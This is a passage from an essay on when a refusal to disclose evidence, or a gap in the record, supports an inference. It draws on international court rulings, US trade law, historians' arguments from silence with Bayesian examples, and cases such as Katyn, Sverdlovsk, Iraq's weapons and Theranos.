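Russia later stopped taking part altogether. ULAG's *Analysis of the ECtHR Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025) dates Russia's last communication to 10 March 2022, shortly before its expulsion from the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the court. The boycott is poor evidence about any particular allegation, because Russia would presumably have ignored false ones as well. Its earlier evasions are stronger evidence, because it was then answering some questions and avoiding others.

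The judges found that Russia's obstruction was a separate breach of Article 38 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which obliges states to help the court examine a case. This let them condemn the obstruction without treating it as proof of any allegation. They also held that Russia had to identify the laws that authorised its actions in occupied territory. Russia identified none, so the judges recognised no valid legal basis for those actions. They reached that conclusion by applying the burden of proof, without guessing what Russia was hiding.

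### Adverse facts available

American trade law openly uses adverse inferences as both evidence and penalty. The US Department of Commerce investigates foreign companies that sell goods in the United States at unfairly low prices, but it cannot compel them to hand over their records. Section 1677e of Title 19 of the US Code sets out how the department should proceed if they don't answer.

Whenever necessary information is missing, even if nobody is at fault, the department fills the gap with "facts otherwise available", such as figures from other companies or from the complaint that started the case. If a party has failed to cooperate "to the best of its ability", the department may choose the available facts that are worst for that party. Trade lawyers call this "adverse facts available". It is meant to ensure that no company does better by staying silent than by answering.

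In *De Cecco v. United States* (2000), a case about Italian pasta, a federal appeals court said that the penalty rate should be a reasonably accurate estimate of the company's actual rate, with an increase to deter others from refusing to cooperate. Congress loosened this requirement in 2015. The department no longer has to estimate what the rate would have been if the company had cooperated, or show that its chosen rate reflects commercial reality.

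Governments can trigger the rule too, and this sometimes harms companies that did cooperate. In investigations of Chinese subsidies, the department asked the Chinese government how a state bank's export credit programme worked, and the government withheld some of the details. The department then treated Chinese exporters as having benefited from the programme, even when they supplied statements from their American customers denying any use of it. The US Court of International Trade repeatedly sent such decisions back, asking why the missing details were needed to check those statements.

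If an official notice says that an exporter "benefited from" a subsidy, a summariser should check whether the finding is based on adverse facts available. If it is, the exporter may never have received any money, and the stated rate may include a penalty for another party's failure to provide information.

### Why some tribunals infer and others don't

Judges don't draw an inference simply because they asked for the evidence and the state refused.

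| Case | What the state kept back | Did the tribunal ask for it? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corfu Channel, Albania | No particular item, but it controlled the coast | It asked for an explanation and sent experts, whom Albania admitted | Freer use of circumstantial evidence |
| Corfu Channel, Britain | Naval orders | Yes | No inference |
| Bosnia v Serbia | Unredacted minutes | No | No inference |
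| Timurtaş v Turkey | A secret military document | Yes | Inference that the father's copy was genuine |
| Ukraine and the Netherlands v Russia | Access for monitors; answers and documents | Yes, for answers and documents | Inferences, and a separate breach for not cooperating |
| US trade investigations | Answers to official questions | Yes | Inference and penalty combined |

A formal request makes a refusal easier to interpret. It shows that the state knew exactly what the judges wanted and had a chance to explain its refusal or offer a summary. Without a request, it may be unclear whether the state refused. But Britain received a formal request, and the judges still drew no adverse inference.

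The gravity of the charge and the standard of proof explain more. Suppose the other evidence puts an accusation at 60%, and judges need to be 98% sure before they convict a state of genocide. For a refusal to close that gap, a guilty government would have to be about 33 times as likely to refuse as an innocent one. If 80% of innocent governments would also refuse, the refusal can raise the probability to 65% at most. The same refusal could just decide an ordinary civil case, by raising a claim from 45% to slightly over 50%. Judges who apply a very strict standard can therefore ignore most refusals without changing the result.

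This can't be the whole explanation, because the European Court of Human Rights also requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. In most of these cases, it already had strong evidence from other sources and used the state's silence to resolve a narrower question, such as whether a photocopy was genuine or why a witness came forward late. Those inferences are safer than concluding from blacked-out minutes that a government intended genocide. The court's role also matters. Its member states have promised to help it establish the facts, and if it required evidence that only the state held, many victims could never win.

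The judges in the Bosnian case decided, without reading the missing passages, that Serbia's responsibility for committing genocide was unproved. A summariser doesn't have to meet a court's standard of proof, and it shouldn't treat a court's caution as a finding about the missing evidence.

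## How historians reason from missing records

Historians can't order anyone to produce a document, and the people who could explain a gap in the record are usually dead. So historians have had to work out when a gap is evidence of anything. Much of this work concerns the argument from silence, which infers that something did not happen because sources that should mention it do not. An adverse inference leads to the opposite conclusion. The company's defenders argue from silence when they say that no inspector ever reported solvent at the factory, while its accusers draw an adverse inference when they treat the locked gate as a reason to think there was something to report.

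### The classic conditions

In their manual of 1898, the French historians Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos gave a strict account of the argument, which Brooks (2017), in *Arguments From Silence*, cites as a statement of the modern position. They reasoned that silence could prove an event didn't happen only if people wrote everything down and every document survived. Since neither is true, a historian has to show three things:

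- The writer would have known about the event.
- The writer would have wanted to record it.
- The record would have survived.

These conditions hold best for complete lists. The Roman historian Tacitus set out to name all the peoples of Germany, so Langlois and Seignobos concluded that any people missing from his list did not exist there at the time. The conditions hold poorly for most other things. Earthquakes and whale strandings, for example, prove far more common than the written record suggests once someone starts collecting reports of them. The two historians also mocked the belief in the "good old times", which rests on the lack of documents in which peasants complain, even though officials had kept those complaints out of the record.

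Later manuals repeated the conditions with small changes. Scriptural Mormonism's *Gilbert J. Garraghan on the Argument from Silence* (2024) reprints a passage from a 1946 manual in which Garraghan required certainty that a silent writer would have known of the event. He warned that a writer may also be silent out of ignorance, forgetfulness or choice.

*The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (Duncan, 2012) summarises a 1966 article in which the philosopher John Lange restated the conditions for an argument from silence. Drawing on earlier manuals, Lange asked for a surviving document whose author meant to list every event of a certain kind and could not have overlooked the one in question. He did not insist that the argument be conclusive every time, because historians would then have to give up many conclusions that most people consider reasonable. He thought historians had to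 judge each silence on its own facts, and he hoped that a historian and a probability theorist would one day work out some guidelines together.

If a factory's own discharge log has no entry for solvent, the person who kept it may have had a reason to leave one out, even though the log is supposed to list every release and so looks like the kind of document Lange had in mind. An inspector's log would be much better evidence, provided that the inspector had access to the factory.

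### Putting numbers on a silence

In 2014, the philosopher Timothy McGrew proposed guidelines similar to Lange's. Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* explains that McGrew's method turns each condition into a probability. The first is the probability that the author noticed the event if it happened, the second that the author wrote it down if they noticed it, and the third that the record survived and is known to historians if it was written. Multiplying the three gives a rough probability that the event, if it happened, would have left a known record. Silence is nearly certain if the event never happened, so historians can then use Bayes' rule to calculate how much the silence should lower the probability that it did.

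The table starts from an even chance that the event happened and gives each step the same probability.

| Probability of each step | Chance that a true event leaves a record | Chance that it never happened, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 97% | 97% |
| 0.95 | 86% | 88% |
| 0.90 | 73% | 79% |
| 0.67 | 30% | 59% |
| 0.50 | 13% | 53% |

A historian who is 90% sure of every step will probably find the argument very strong, but it still leaves about one chance in five that the event happened. The middle step is easy to overrate. Pliny the Younger saw Vesuvius erupt in the year 79 and later described the eruption in two detailed letters to Tacitus, without mentioning that it destroyed Pompeii and Herculaneum.

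The argument weakens further when it passes through several people. Milstead's main example comes from the Victorian writer Walter Cassels, who argued that an early bishop called Papias did not know the Gospels of Luke and John. Papias's own work is lost, so Cassels relied on the church historian Eusebius, who had read it and reported no mention of those Gospels. His critic J. B. Lightfoot objected that this was a silence about a silence. For a mention to reach us, Papias had to notice the Gospels and record them, and his record had to survive; Eusebius then had to notice and record what Papias wrote, and that record had to survive too. If each of these six steps had a probability of 0.95, the argument would raise an even chance that Papias did not know the Gospels to about 79%, but at 0.6 each it would raise it only to 51%.

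A language model that finds no report of dumping is often in Cassels's position. The newspaper may have reported nothing because the regulator reported nothing, and the regulator may never have visited the site.

Lange doubted that anyone could find the right probabilities for a unique event, and McGrew's method doesn't remove that difficulty. Duncan goes further and argues that the force of these arguments depends largely on whether the audience trusts the expert who makes them. His example is Sherlock Holmes, who infers from a dog's failure to bark that it knew the horse thief. Nobody in the story asks whether somebody had drugged the dog, or whether the witnesses had slept through the barking. Splitting the argument into steps at least lets a doubter question each one.

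### Where absence is good evidence

Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to an 1895 paper on glaciers, whose author credited it to the geologist Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell himself argued from absence. Other geologists thought the sea had once covered much of the country, and he replied that it would have left traces in many places where nobody had found any.

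Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, explained in 2009 why both the saying and Bell's argument can seem right. Failing to find evidence always counts a little against a hypothesis that predicts it, but the effect is tiny when a search had little chance of success. Efraim Wallach adapted Sober's model to archaeology in 2019. Suppose that people who lived on a site for a generation are certain to have left some traces there, and that a search detects traces with probability a. An uninhabited site may still contain a stray piece of pottery from the period, with probability s. An empty search then favours the view that nobody lived there by:

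likelihood ratio = (1 − a × s) / (1 − a)

With s at 0.1, a hunt for rare fossils, which would typically detect traces only 10% of the time, gives a ratio of 1.1. A surface walk of a site might detect traces 20% of the time and gives about 1.2. A careful excavation that detects them 80% of the time gives 4.6, which raises a 50% probability to 82%.

Wallach argues that archaeologists can often treat a lack of remains as evidence that people were absent, because settled people leave huge quantities of distinctive rubbish, and stone and pottery last. In the 1930s, Judith Marquet-Krause excavated et-Tell, the site most scholars identified with the biblical city of Ai. She found remains from earlier and later periods but almost nothing from the centuries when Joshua was supposed to have conquered it. Many scholars concluded that the conquest had not happened. A few suggested that later activity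 had removed every trace, but most of their colleagues regarded this as an excuse.

Wallach also gives cases where reasoning from missing evidence fails. Nomads leave little behind, papyrus rots, and an empty trench is poor evidence about a continent. He thinks written history rarely meets his standard, except where an archive of routine paperwork survives intact.

Historians can judge whether missing records would have survived by looking at neighbouring periods. Brewer describes the geologist Robert Stern's argument that Earth's plates stopped moving for several hundred million years. Rocks from before and after that interval preserve signs of moving plates, so Stern thinks rocks from the interval would have preserved any such signs too. A similar argument applies to an archive with complete police files for 1950 and 1956 but none for the years between, although someone may have had a motive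 to remove the files, which wasn't true of the rocks.

### Marco Polo and the missing tea

In 1995 Frances Wood, a librarian and specialist on China, argued that Marco Polo never reached the country he described. World of Books' *Did Marco Polo Go to China?*, a bookseller's description of her book, lists the omissions that troubled her: Polo did not mention tea, foot-binding or the Great Wall, and no Chinese record mentions his family. *Marco Polo really did go to China, new study finds* (2012) outlines a rival account of his sources, in which he got no further than the Black Sea and Persia and pieced his book together from merchants' talk and Persian books that no longer exist.

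Her argument has trouble meeting any of the classic conditions. Most of the Great Wall that tourists visit today was built under the Ming dynasty, long after Polo had gone home. He spent his time mainly among Mongols and other foreigners, and well-born women with bound feet seldom appeared in public. He must have come across tea but may not have thought it worth mentioning. A Venetian merchant of the 1290s did not share today's idea of what is typically Chinese, yet the sceptics rely on Polo's silence about just those things, as Kampmann (2014) points out in *Marco Polo Was in China*.

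Polo's absence from Chinese records is also weak evidence that he never went to China. Asia for Educators' *Did Marco Polo Really Go To China?*, a Columbia University review of the book, notes that Chinese sources of the period leave out many foreigners who served the Mongols. His absence does count against his claim to have governed the city of Yangzhou, since local records are more likely to name a governor than a passing merchant.

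The omissions Wood cites are also weak evidence for either story. An author who stayed at home and collected merchants' tales and Persian books about China would probably have heard or read about tea too. If he was about as likely to leave it out as a real traveller was, the omission favours neither story, however strange it looks.

The strongest replies used what Polo did write. Hans Ulrich Vogel, a historian of China, compared Polo's descriptions of paper money, salt production and taxes with Chinese documents. He told the History News Network in *Marco Polo Really Did Go to China* that these complex details were the best evidence for the journey. Polo also named three envoys he said he left China with, bound for Persia. In the 1940s the Chinese scholar Yang Zhijiu published an official document from 1290 that names the same three men. It doesn't mention Polo, but he would have had trouble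 learning their names if he had never travelled beyond the Black Sea.

Most specialists now think Marco Polo went to China. *Reconsidering Marco Polo* (Frog in Well, 2012) remains sceptical and doubts that the two camps will ever agree, given the nature of the sources. But his accurate details about salt and money are much stronger evidence than his failure to mention tea, because a man who had never been there would have found them hard to get right.

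### Records hidden on purpose

If somebody tampered with the record, historians can't assume that evidence of an event would have survived, so its absence is no longer evidence that the event didn't happen. Brooks gives the example of Mary Shelley, who left her late husband's love affairs out of the first edition of his letters. Readers know about the omission only because later editors printed the missing material. Brooks also mentions the *Diatessaron*, a combined version of the Gospels that a fifth-century bishop condemned as heretical. Only one scrap of the Greek text has been found.

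Britain hid records on a far larger scale as its empire ended. In 1961 Iain Macleod, the colonial secretary, told officials which papers they must not leave to newly independent governments. These were papers that might embarrass the British government, the police, the army or civil servants, papers that might expose informers or intelligence sources, and papers that the new ministers might use unethically. Officials flew some of these papers to London and destroyed others. Under one set of instructions, they were to break up the ashes after burning papers, or sink the papers in weighted crates in deep water far from the coast.

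Colonial officials also concealed the gaps. In some colonies they divided files into a "legacy" series for the new government and a secret "watch" series, and replaced the files they removed with dummies. Their instructions were that the existence of the watch series, "though it may be guessed at, should never be revealed." A historian looking for gaps in such an archive could easily have missed them.

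The papers in London were found because of a lawsuit. In 2009 five elderly Kenyans sued the British government over torture in detention camps during the Mau Mau uprising of the 1950s. The historian David Anderson, an expert witness for them, told the court about evidence that officials had removed some 1,500 files from Kenya at independence. The Foreign Office had earlier failed to find them. In early 2011 it located the files at Hanslope Park, a high-security government site in Buckinghamshire, along with papers from other colonies. It first counted about 8,800 files from 37 territories, and the National Archives eventually opened nearly 20,000 to the public.

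Anthony Cary, a former diplomat who investigated for the Foreign Office, mainly blamed poor institutional memory. But he also found that some staff had known of the files and treated them as a "guilty secret." So even with the files available, it was hard to tell whether staff had deliberately concealed them or had forgotten them because it was convenient.

The papers helped show that senior officials knew about the violence in the camps. In 1957 Kenya's attorney general advised the governor on how guards could lawfully use force against detainees, and wrote that "if we are going to sin, we must sin quietly." In 2012 a judge allowed three of the claims to go to trial despite the long delay, partly because so many documents had survived. The following year the government expressed regret and agreed to pay £19.9 million to settle with 5,228 Kenyans.

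The files revealed less than their discovery suggested. Anderson and another historian, Caroline Elkins, had already published books on the abuses in 2005, using other archives and the memories of survivors. Many of the Hanslope files deal with routine administration. Historians who hoped to learn more about the killing of 24 unarmed villagers at Batang Kali in Malaya in 1948 found little. Nobody can tell from this gap whether officials burned the important papers or never wrote any.

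Elkins's research in Kenya better illustrates what a proven gap can establish. Three government departments had each kept a file on every detainee, and the official number of detainees was about 80,000, so there should have been some 240,000 files. In years of searching she found a few hundred. This is an excellent argument from absence because she knew that clerks had made the files and roughly how many there were, and it shows that somebody got rid of them. But bureaucracies also throw out old personal files to save space, and she couldn't work out from the gap how many people had died. She therefore turned to census figures and calculated that between 130,000 and 300,000 Kikuyu were unaccounted for. The demographer John Blacker later analysed the census data and estimated about 50,000 excess deaths, half of them children under ten.

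### The order nobody found

No historian has found a written order from Hitler to murder Europe's Jews. David Irving, a British writer, emphasized this and for years offered $1,000 to anyone who could produce a wartime document proving that Hitler knew of the murders. When the American historian Deborah Lipstadt called him a Holocaust denier, he sued her and her publisher, Penguin, for libel. English law required them to prove that what she had written was substantially true. A single judge, Charles Gray, tried the case in London in 2000.

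The missing order fails two of the classic conditions. Hitler gave many important instructions orally, and his subordinates avoided writing plainly about the killing. Heinrich Himmler, who ran the SS, told its senior officers in 1943 that the killing was a page of their history that nobody had written or ever would write. In the last months of the war, the SS burned files and blew up the gas chambers at Auschwitz. If an order from Hitler had only a 5% chance of being written down and surviving, failing to find one has a likelihood ratio of 0.95, which would lower the probability that he gave the order from 90% to 89.5%.

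In 1939 Hitler signed a paper authorising the murder of disabled patients. His willingness to put such things in writing makes a second document somewhat more likely, but the first became an embarrassment when the programme caused protests, which gave him a reason not to repeat it.

Historians had plenty of other evidence. In August 1941 the head of the Gestapo told the killing squads in the Soviet Union that Hitler was to receive regular reports on their work. A report that Himmler prepared for Hitler in December 1942 listed 363,211 Jews as executed in four months. Irving conceded during the trial that Hitler had known about and approved the mass shootings in the east. Gray thought there was substantial circumstantial evidence of Hitler's part in the wider extermination.

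Irving also argued from an absence at Auschwitz. Witnesses had said that guards dropped poison through holes in the roof of one underground gas chamber, and Irving claimed that the ruined roof had no holes. Gray held that this "falls far short of being a good reason" for rejecting the combined evidence of documents, witnesses and buildings. The roof had collapsed in pieces, so any holes might not have been visible. In 2004 three researchers published a study of the rubble in which they identified remains of the holes.

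Irving lost the case. Gray said that he was judging how Irving had treated the evidence, not writing a history of the Holocaust. Irving had treated the lack of one document as decisive while explaining away the documents that existed.

### Power over the archive

The Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot thought historians paid too little attention to why some people leave records and others don't. In *Silencing the Past* (1995) he argued that silences enter history at four points: when people make sources, when they assemble archives, when they retrieve facts to tell a story, and when they decide which stories matter. Power affects each one. A record can therefore be one-sided even if nobody destroyed any documents. Enslaved people in Haiti, for example, left few documents of their own, and the planters who did write could not imagine that slaves might plan and win a revolution,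 even while it was happening.

Records are often missing for reasons other than deliberate destruction, so many arguments from silence look naive. The residents by the river may have no laboratory, no press office and no reason to expect that anyone will keep their letters. If a summariser finds forty statements from the company and two from the residents, the difference reflects each side's ability to publish and isn't evidence that the company was right.

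But people can also use the idea to defend almost any conclusion. An accusation becomes impossible to refute if someone accepts it when documents support it and, when there are none, assumes the powerful must have suppressed them. Brooks points out that if a thing never existed, the only evidence of that would be a lack of records.

Trouillot insisted that what happened differs from what people say happened, and he argued from evidence. Many writers assumed that the Haitian king Henry Christophe named his palace, Sans-Souci, after Frederick the Great's palace at Potsdam. Trouillot pointed out that Christophe had killed a rival officer called Sans Souci close to where the palace stood, and suggested that the name helped to erase the memory of him. He also used an argument from silence. The German geographer Karl Ritter, who visited just after Christophe's death, described the palace in detail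 and stressed how European it was, but didn't mention Potsdam. A German visitor would very likely have noticed and mentioned a resemblance, so the omission is some evidence against the Potsdam explanation, though Christophe could have borrowed the name without copying the building.

A claim that somebody suppressed evidence therefore needs its own support, such as a destruction order, a numbered file missing from its series, or a witness who saw the records burned. Macleod's instruction is about the strongest evidence of this kind, but it still leaves uncertain what the destroyed records contained, because it required officials to remove the names of informers as well as proof of wrongdoing.

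Suppose a colonial office held 1,000 files, of which 50 recorded abuse, 300 named informers or intelligence sources, and 650 were routine. If officials burned 80% of the sensitive files of both kinds and 10% of the routine ones, they burned 345 files, of which 40 recorded abuse. A burned file was more than twice as likely as an average one to record abuse (12% compared with 5%), but most of the burned files named informers or sources. A historian could accurately write that officials burned files before independence, but would need a witness, a surviving copy or an index of the files' contents to write that officials burned the evidence of torture.

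## What blocked inspections turned out to hide

In a few famous disputes, somebody eventually got past the refusal to allow inspection by opening an archive, tracing the dead or invading the country. We can therefore compare what observers inferred with what was there.

### Katyn

In April 1943 the German government announced the discovery of mass graves of Polish officers in the Katyn forest, near Smolensk in occupied Russia. Soviet troops had captured the officers in 1939. Germany accused the NKVD, the Soviet secret police, of shooting them in the spring of 1940, when the Soviet Union still held the area. The Soviet government replied that the Germans had killed them in 1941.

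The Polish government in exile asked the International Red Cross for a neutral inquiry. According to the U.S. State Department's *The Katyn Mass Graves* (1951), the Red Cross answered that it could send investigators only if all the interested parties agreed, and the Soviet government never did. Moscow instead broke off relations with the exiled government. Biddle, the American ambassador to that government, reported in a telegram that Moscow wanted the Polish leader to withdraw the request publicly.

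Stalin (1943) justified his refusal in a message to President Roosevelt, saying that any investigation at the site would be a farce because the Germans controlled it and had picked the Poles who took part. Stalin was lying about the murders, but his objection was reasonable. Churchill also told him that nobody could tolerate an inquiry "held under Nazi auspices". If 70% of innocent governments would have refused an inquiry behind enemy lines, the refusal could multiply the odds of Soviet guilt by at most 1.4.

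One of the best analyses of the time didn't rely on the refusal at all. In May 1943 Owen O'Malley, the British ambassador to the exiled Poles, sent the Foreign Office five grounds for doubting Moscow's denials, and the Red Cross episode was not among them. The officers' families had received letters until the spring of 1940 and then nothing. When Polish officials asked about the men, Moscow told them variously that it had released them, that they were perhaps in Germany, or that it had no information. After the German announcement, Soviet spokesmen first suggested that the bones came from an archaeological dig. O'Malley thought this confusion made sense only if Moscow "had something to hide". (Another of his grounds was poor. He wrote that the German army rarely murdered prisoners of war, but about three million Soviet prisoners died in German captivity.)

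Stalin's objection lost its force that autumn, when the Red Army recaptured Smolensk. The Soviet government now controlled the graves and could have invited neutral investigators. It ran its own inquiry in January 1944, let some foreign journalists watch part of it, and asked no foreign authority to take part. An innocent government would have gained a lot from a neutral verdict, so excluding foreign investigators in 1944 was stronger evidence of guilt than the refusal in 1943.

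Observers disagreed for years about who was responsible. The U.S. House Select Committee's *The Katyn Forest Massacre* (1952) blamed the NKVD but also recorded that Roosevelt had told an envoy in 1944 that he was "absolutely convinced the Russians did not do this." Moscow continued to destroy evidence. According to the Institute of National Remembrance's *A statement in connection with Russian attempts to distort the truth*, Khrushchev authorised the destruction of the victims' personal files in 1959. The Soviet Union admitted on 13 April 1990 that its secret police had killed the officers (UPI, 1990). Gregory's *Scurrilous Provocation* puts the total at about 22,000 Poles, 4,421 of them shot in the Katyn forest.

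The American army lost evidence about Katyn too. The Germans had taken a captured American colonel, John Van Vliet, to see the graves, and in May 1945 he reported to army intelligence in Washington that the Soviets were guilty. A general marked the only copy top secret, and it disappeared. The U.S. House Select Committee believed somebody had removed or purposely destroyed it. The United States had not killed the officers, but it had an alliance with Moscow to protect. So a missing file on Katyn was poor evidence that the government that lost it had committed the massacre.

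### Sverdlovsk and yellow rain

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city closed to foreigners. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials thought spores had escaped from a military laboratory, but no outside team could go there to investigate. The National Security Archive describes a March 1980 reply headed "A Germ of Lying", in which the Soviet news agency Tass argued that anthrax was endemic in the area and that Washington wanted to speed up the arms race.

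American intelligence analysts quickly rejected the meat story. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* notes that some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, were inclined to believe it. In 1988 a Soviet scientist brought autopsy records and photographs to the United States to support the story. The Soviet side had chosen what to bring, so this evidence deserved the same caution as a tour where the company decides where to dig.

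Meselson led independent investigators to the city in 1992 and 1993. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979*, mapped where the victims had lived and worked. Most had been in a narrow zone running from the military facility to the city's southern edge. Farther south, livestock had died along the same line, which matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak. Bad meat would not have caused cases along the wind's path, and the investigators concluded that the facility had released the anthrax into the air.

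PBS Frontline cites a former senior official in the Soviet weapons programme, who said workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter. It also reported that Western inspectors had still never entered the facility. The investigators didn't need to enter it, because the authorities could not withhold the wind records or the addresses of the dead.

In the yellow rain affair, the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal toxins as weapons in South-East Asia, and was almost certainly wrong. Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, made the accusation in September 1981. Refugees from Laos had described a yellow substance falling from the sky, and Washington said that samples contained the toxins. UN experts asked to investigate where the attacks had allegedly happened, but the accused governments rejected the charge as slander and did not let them in. The experts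 instead interviewed refugees in neighbouring countries, and in 1982 they reported that they could neither prove the allegation nor dismiss the circumstantial evidence.

But the samples had already left the region, and under a microscope the yellow spots were full of pollen. Meselson and the bee specialist Thomas Seeley went to Thailand and watched wild honeybees produce showers of yellow droppings. British government chemists found no toxins in the samples they tested. The US government never withdrew the charge, but most scientists who have studied the evidence reject it.

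Anyone who relied on the refusals alone would have reached the same conclusion about Sverdlovsk and Laos, and would have been wrong about Laos. Laos was a closed communist state that would probably have kept the experts out whether or not it had anything to hide, so its refusal was very weak evidence that it was hiding something.

Even a suspicious explanation can come from an innocent party. Soviet scientists suggested to the UN that the toxins came from a fungus on elephant grass, which they said the Americans had spread during the Vietnam War. O'Malley had been right to see guilt in Moscow's shifting stories about Katyn, partly because Moscow must have known what had happened to its own prisoners. But a government that doesn't know why yellow spots are falling on villages may also invent a bad explanation.

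### Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and let inspectors verify that it had. Iraq obstructed the inspectors from the start, and in the early years the obstruction was hiding weapons work. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors tried to photograph trucks that turned out to be carrying uranium enrichment equipment. Until 1995, Iraq also denied having made biological weapons.

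Iraq said it was defending its sovereignty and its president's safety, and that the inspectors included spies. The complaint about spies had some basis, since American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. The inspectors left in December 1998 and could not return for almost four years. In an October 2002 estimate, American intelligence agencies stated flatly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

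After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, searched the country and questioned its officials. The group concluded in its 2004 report that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and had not resumed making chemical weapons. It found a small number of old chemical shells but no stocks of biological weapons. It also learned that the Iraqi intelligence service had run secret laboratories to test poisons, mainly for its own operations. So Iraq did have something to hide, but not the arsenal that other governments suspected.

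The report also offered an explanation for Saddam Hussein's behaviour. He wanted sanctions lifted, but he also wanted Iran to think he might still be dangerous, much like the small state in Baliga and Sjöström's model. Iraq had also destroyed many of its weapons in secret and kept poor records of doing so, which left it without the best evidence in its favour.

The political scientist Robert Jervis studied the mistake in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). He thought it was reasonable to suspect Saddam, given his history and conduct, but that analysts were far too certain. They did not seriously consider other reasons for his obstruction, and they took the lack of direct evidence as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding its weapons. Jervis doubted that better methods would have led them to the truth, which seemed implausible at the time. He thought careful analysts would still have judged that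 Iraq probably had such weapons, but with much less confidence.

That seems a fair verdict on the estimate of October 2002. The same confidence is harder to defend in March 2003, because by then Iraq was letting the inspectors in. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, told the Security Council in February that they had made more than 400 unannounced visits to over 300 sites and had almost always got in promptly. They had found no stockpiles. Iraq still wasn't answering all their questions, but anyone who had counted the earlier obstruction against Iraq should have counted this access in its favor, because an innocent country can't clear itself if a search that finds nothing is taken only as proof that the weapons are well hidden.

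### Theranos

Theranos, an American company founded by Elizabeth Holmes, said it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. It refused to let outsiders examine its machines or publish studies of them, citing trade secrets. The journalist John Carreyrou, who exposed the company in 2015, describes an early warning in his book *Bad Blood* (2018). In 2010 the pharmacy chain Walgreens, which was about to offer the tests in its shops, sent a laboratory consultant to check the technology. Theranos would not let him see its laboratory and turned down his proposal to compare its results with a hospital's. He became suspicious, but Walgreens went ahead, partly because its managers feared losing the deal to a competitor.

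Carreyrou also describes a partial inspection in 2013, when Theranos showed a state inspector a laboratory with ordinary commercial analysers but not the room that held its own devices. Those devices turned out to handle only about a dozen of the more than 200 tests it offered. Federal inspectors later found that the laboratory endangered patients, and in 2016 Theranos cancelled two years of results from its devices. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

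The trade-secret excuse was plausible for some of these refusals. Cristea, Cahan and Ioannidis (2019) found that most of the highest-valued private health-care companies had published little or no influential research, so Theranos's failure to publish was weak evidence of fraud. Its refusal to compare results was much stronger evidence, because a hospital can run its own tests on the same patients and compare the numbers without seeing inside the machine. Few companies with a working product would turn that down, especially when a large customer asked.

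### A genuine photograph from Minab

People can also wrongly distrust a party that has released evidence. On 28 February 2026, American missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes how some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately said that AI had made the picture. Researchers confirmed that it was genuine by matching the site to satellite images and comparing the photograph with video and dozens of other pictures of the same graves.

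The sceptics had some reason to be wary. Alimardani and Rigot trace the distrust to decades of lies and denials by the Iranian state. DW reports that European newsrooms had used AI-manipulated pictures from an Iranian agency. Fake pictures of the burials were also going round. Malashenko (2026), in *Image Of Bodies Wrapped In White Fabric Does NOT Show Mass Funeral*, found signs of AI in one, and the account that first posted it later admitted using AI. Full Fact noted that a viral burial image, also AI-made, did not match the pictures of the graves in Iranian state media.

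This inference was based on a reputation for deceit, which comes from a party's conduct on other occasions, rather than on a refusal to let others check the evidence in dispute. The minister had posted the photograph, which gave strangers something they could check.

A bad reputation is a reason to give little weight to what a party says, but it seldom makes the opposite more likely. Suppose there was a 60% chance that the strike had killed many children, and that Iran would have posted a picture of graves whether or not it had. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the probability stays at 60%. The picture would lower that probability only if Iran were more likely to post it if the children were alive than if they were dead, which is hard to believe. Once researchers had confirmed the photograph from other sources, the minister's honesty no longer mattered.

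The US Department of Defense withheld evidence about Minab. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the results of the department's investigation in July 2026. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published that September in a partisan newsletter, summarised a Bloomberg report on the unreleased review. Officials told Bloomberg that outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI contributed to the American strike. Their accounts are much better evidence than the secrecy, since armed forces often keep such reviews secret.

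### Why famous cases give no base rate

Katyn, Sverdlovsk and Theranos were concealments, while yellow rain and Iraq's supposed stockpiles were false alarms. The fraction of concealments here, three in five, depends on which cases are chosen, so it can't be used as a general rate for refusals. Even these cases are hard to count, because Iraq's obstruction hid weapons work in 1991 but no arsenal in 2002.

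A list of every well-known case would be misleading too, because people remember an exposed concealment and forget a harmless refusal. Suppose that there have been 1,000 refusals, of which 200 hid the thing the accusers suspected and 800 did not. Suppose also that 30% of the concealments eventually come to light, but that only 2% of the harmless refusals ever get a public investigation that clears the party. The invented figures work out like this:

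| | All refusals | Cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hid what the accusers suspected | 200 | 60 |
| Did not | 800 | 16 |
| Share that hid it | 20% | 79% |

Innocence is also harder to demonstrate than guilt. A few documents were enough to show who had killed the Polish officers. Establishing that Iraq had no stockpiles took an invasion and a search of the whole country, and nobody makes that effort to clear a factory that once turned away some scientists.

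The cases that get settled are also unusual because observers generally had other evidence before anyone got in, such as the letters that stopped in 1940 or the pollen in the yellow spots. So it is hard to say how much the refusal itself added to the evidence, even where the suspicion proved correct.

Even a complete list of refusals would not be enough to calculate a likelihood ratio. It could show how many refusers were guilty, but the ratio also depends on how many guilty and innocent parties agreed to an inspection, and those agreements rarely make the news.

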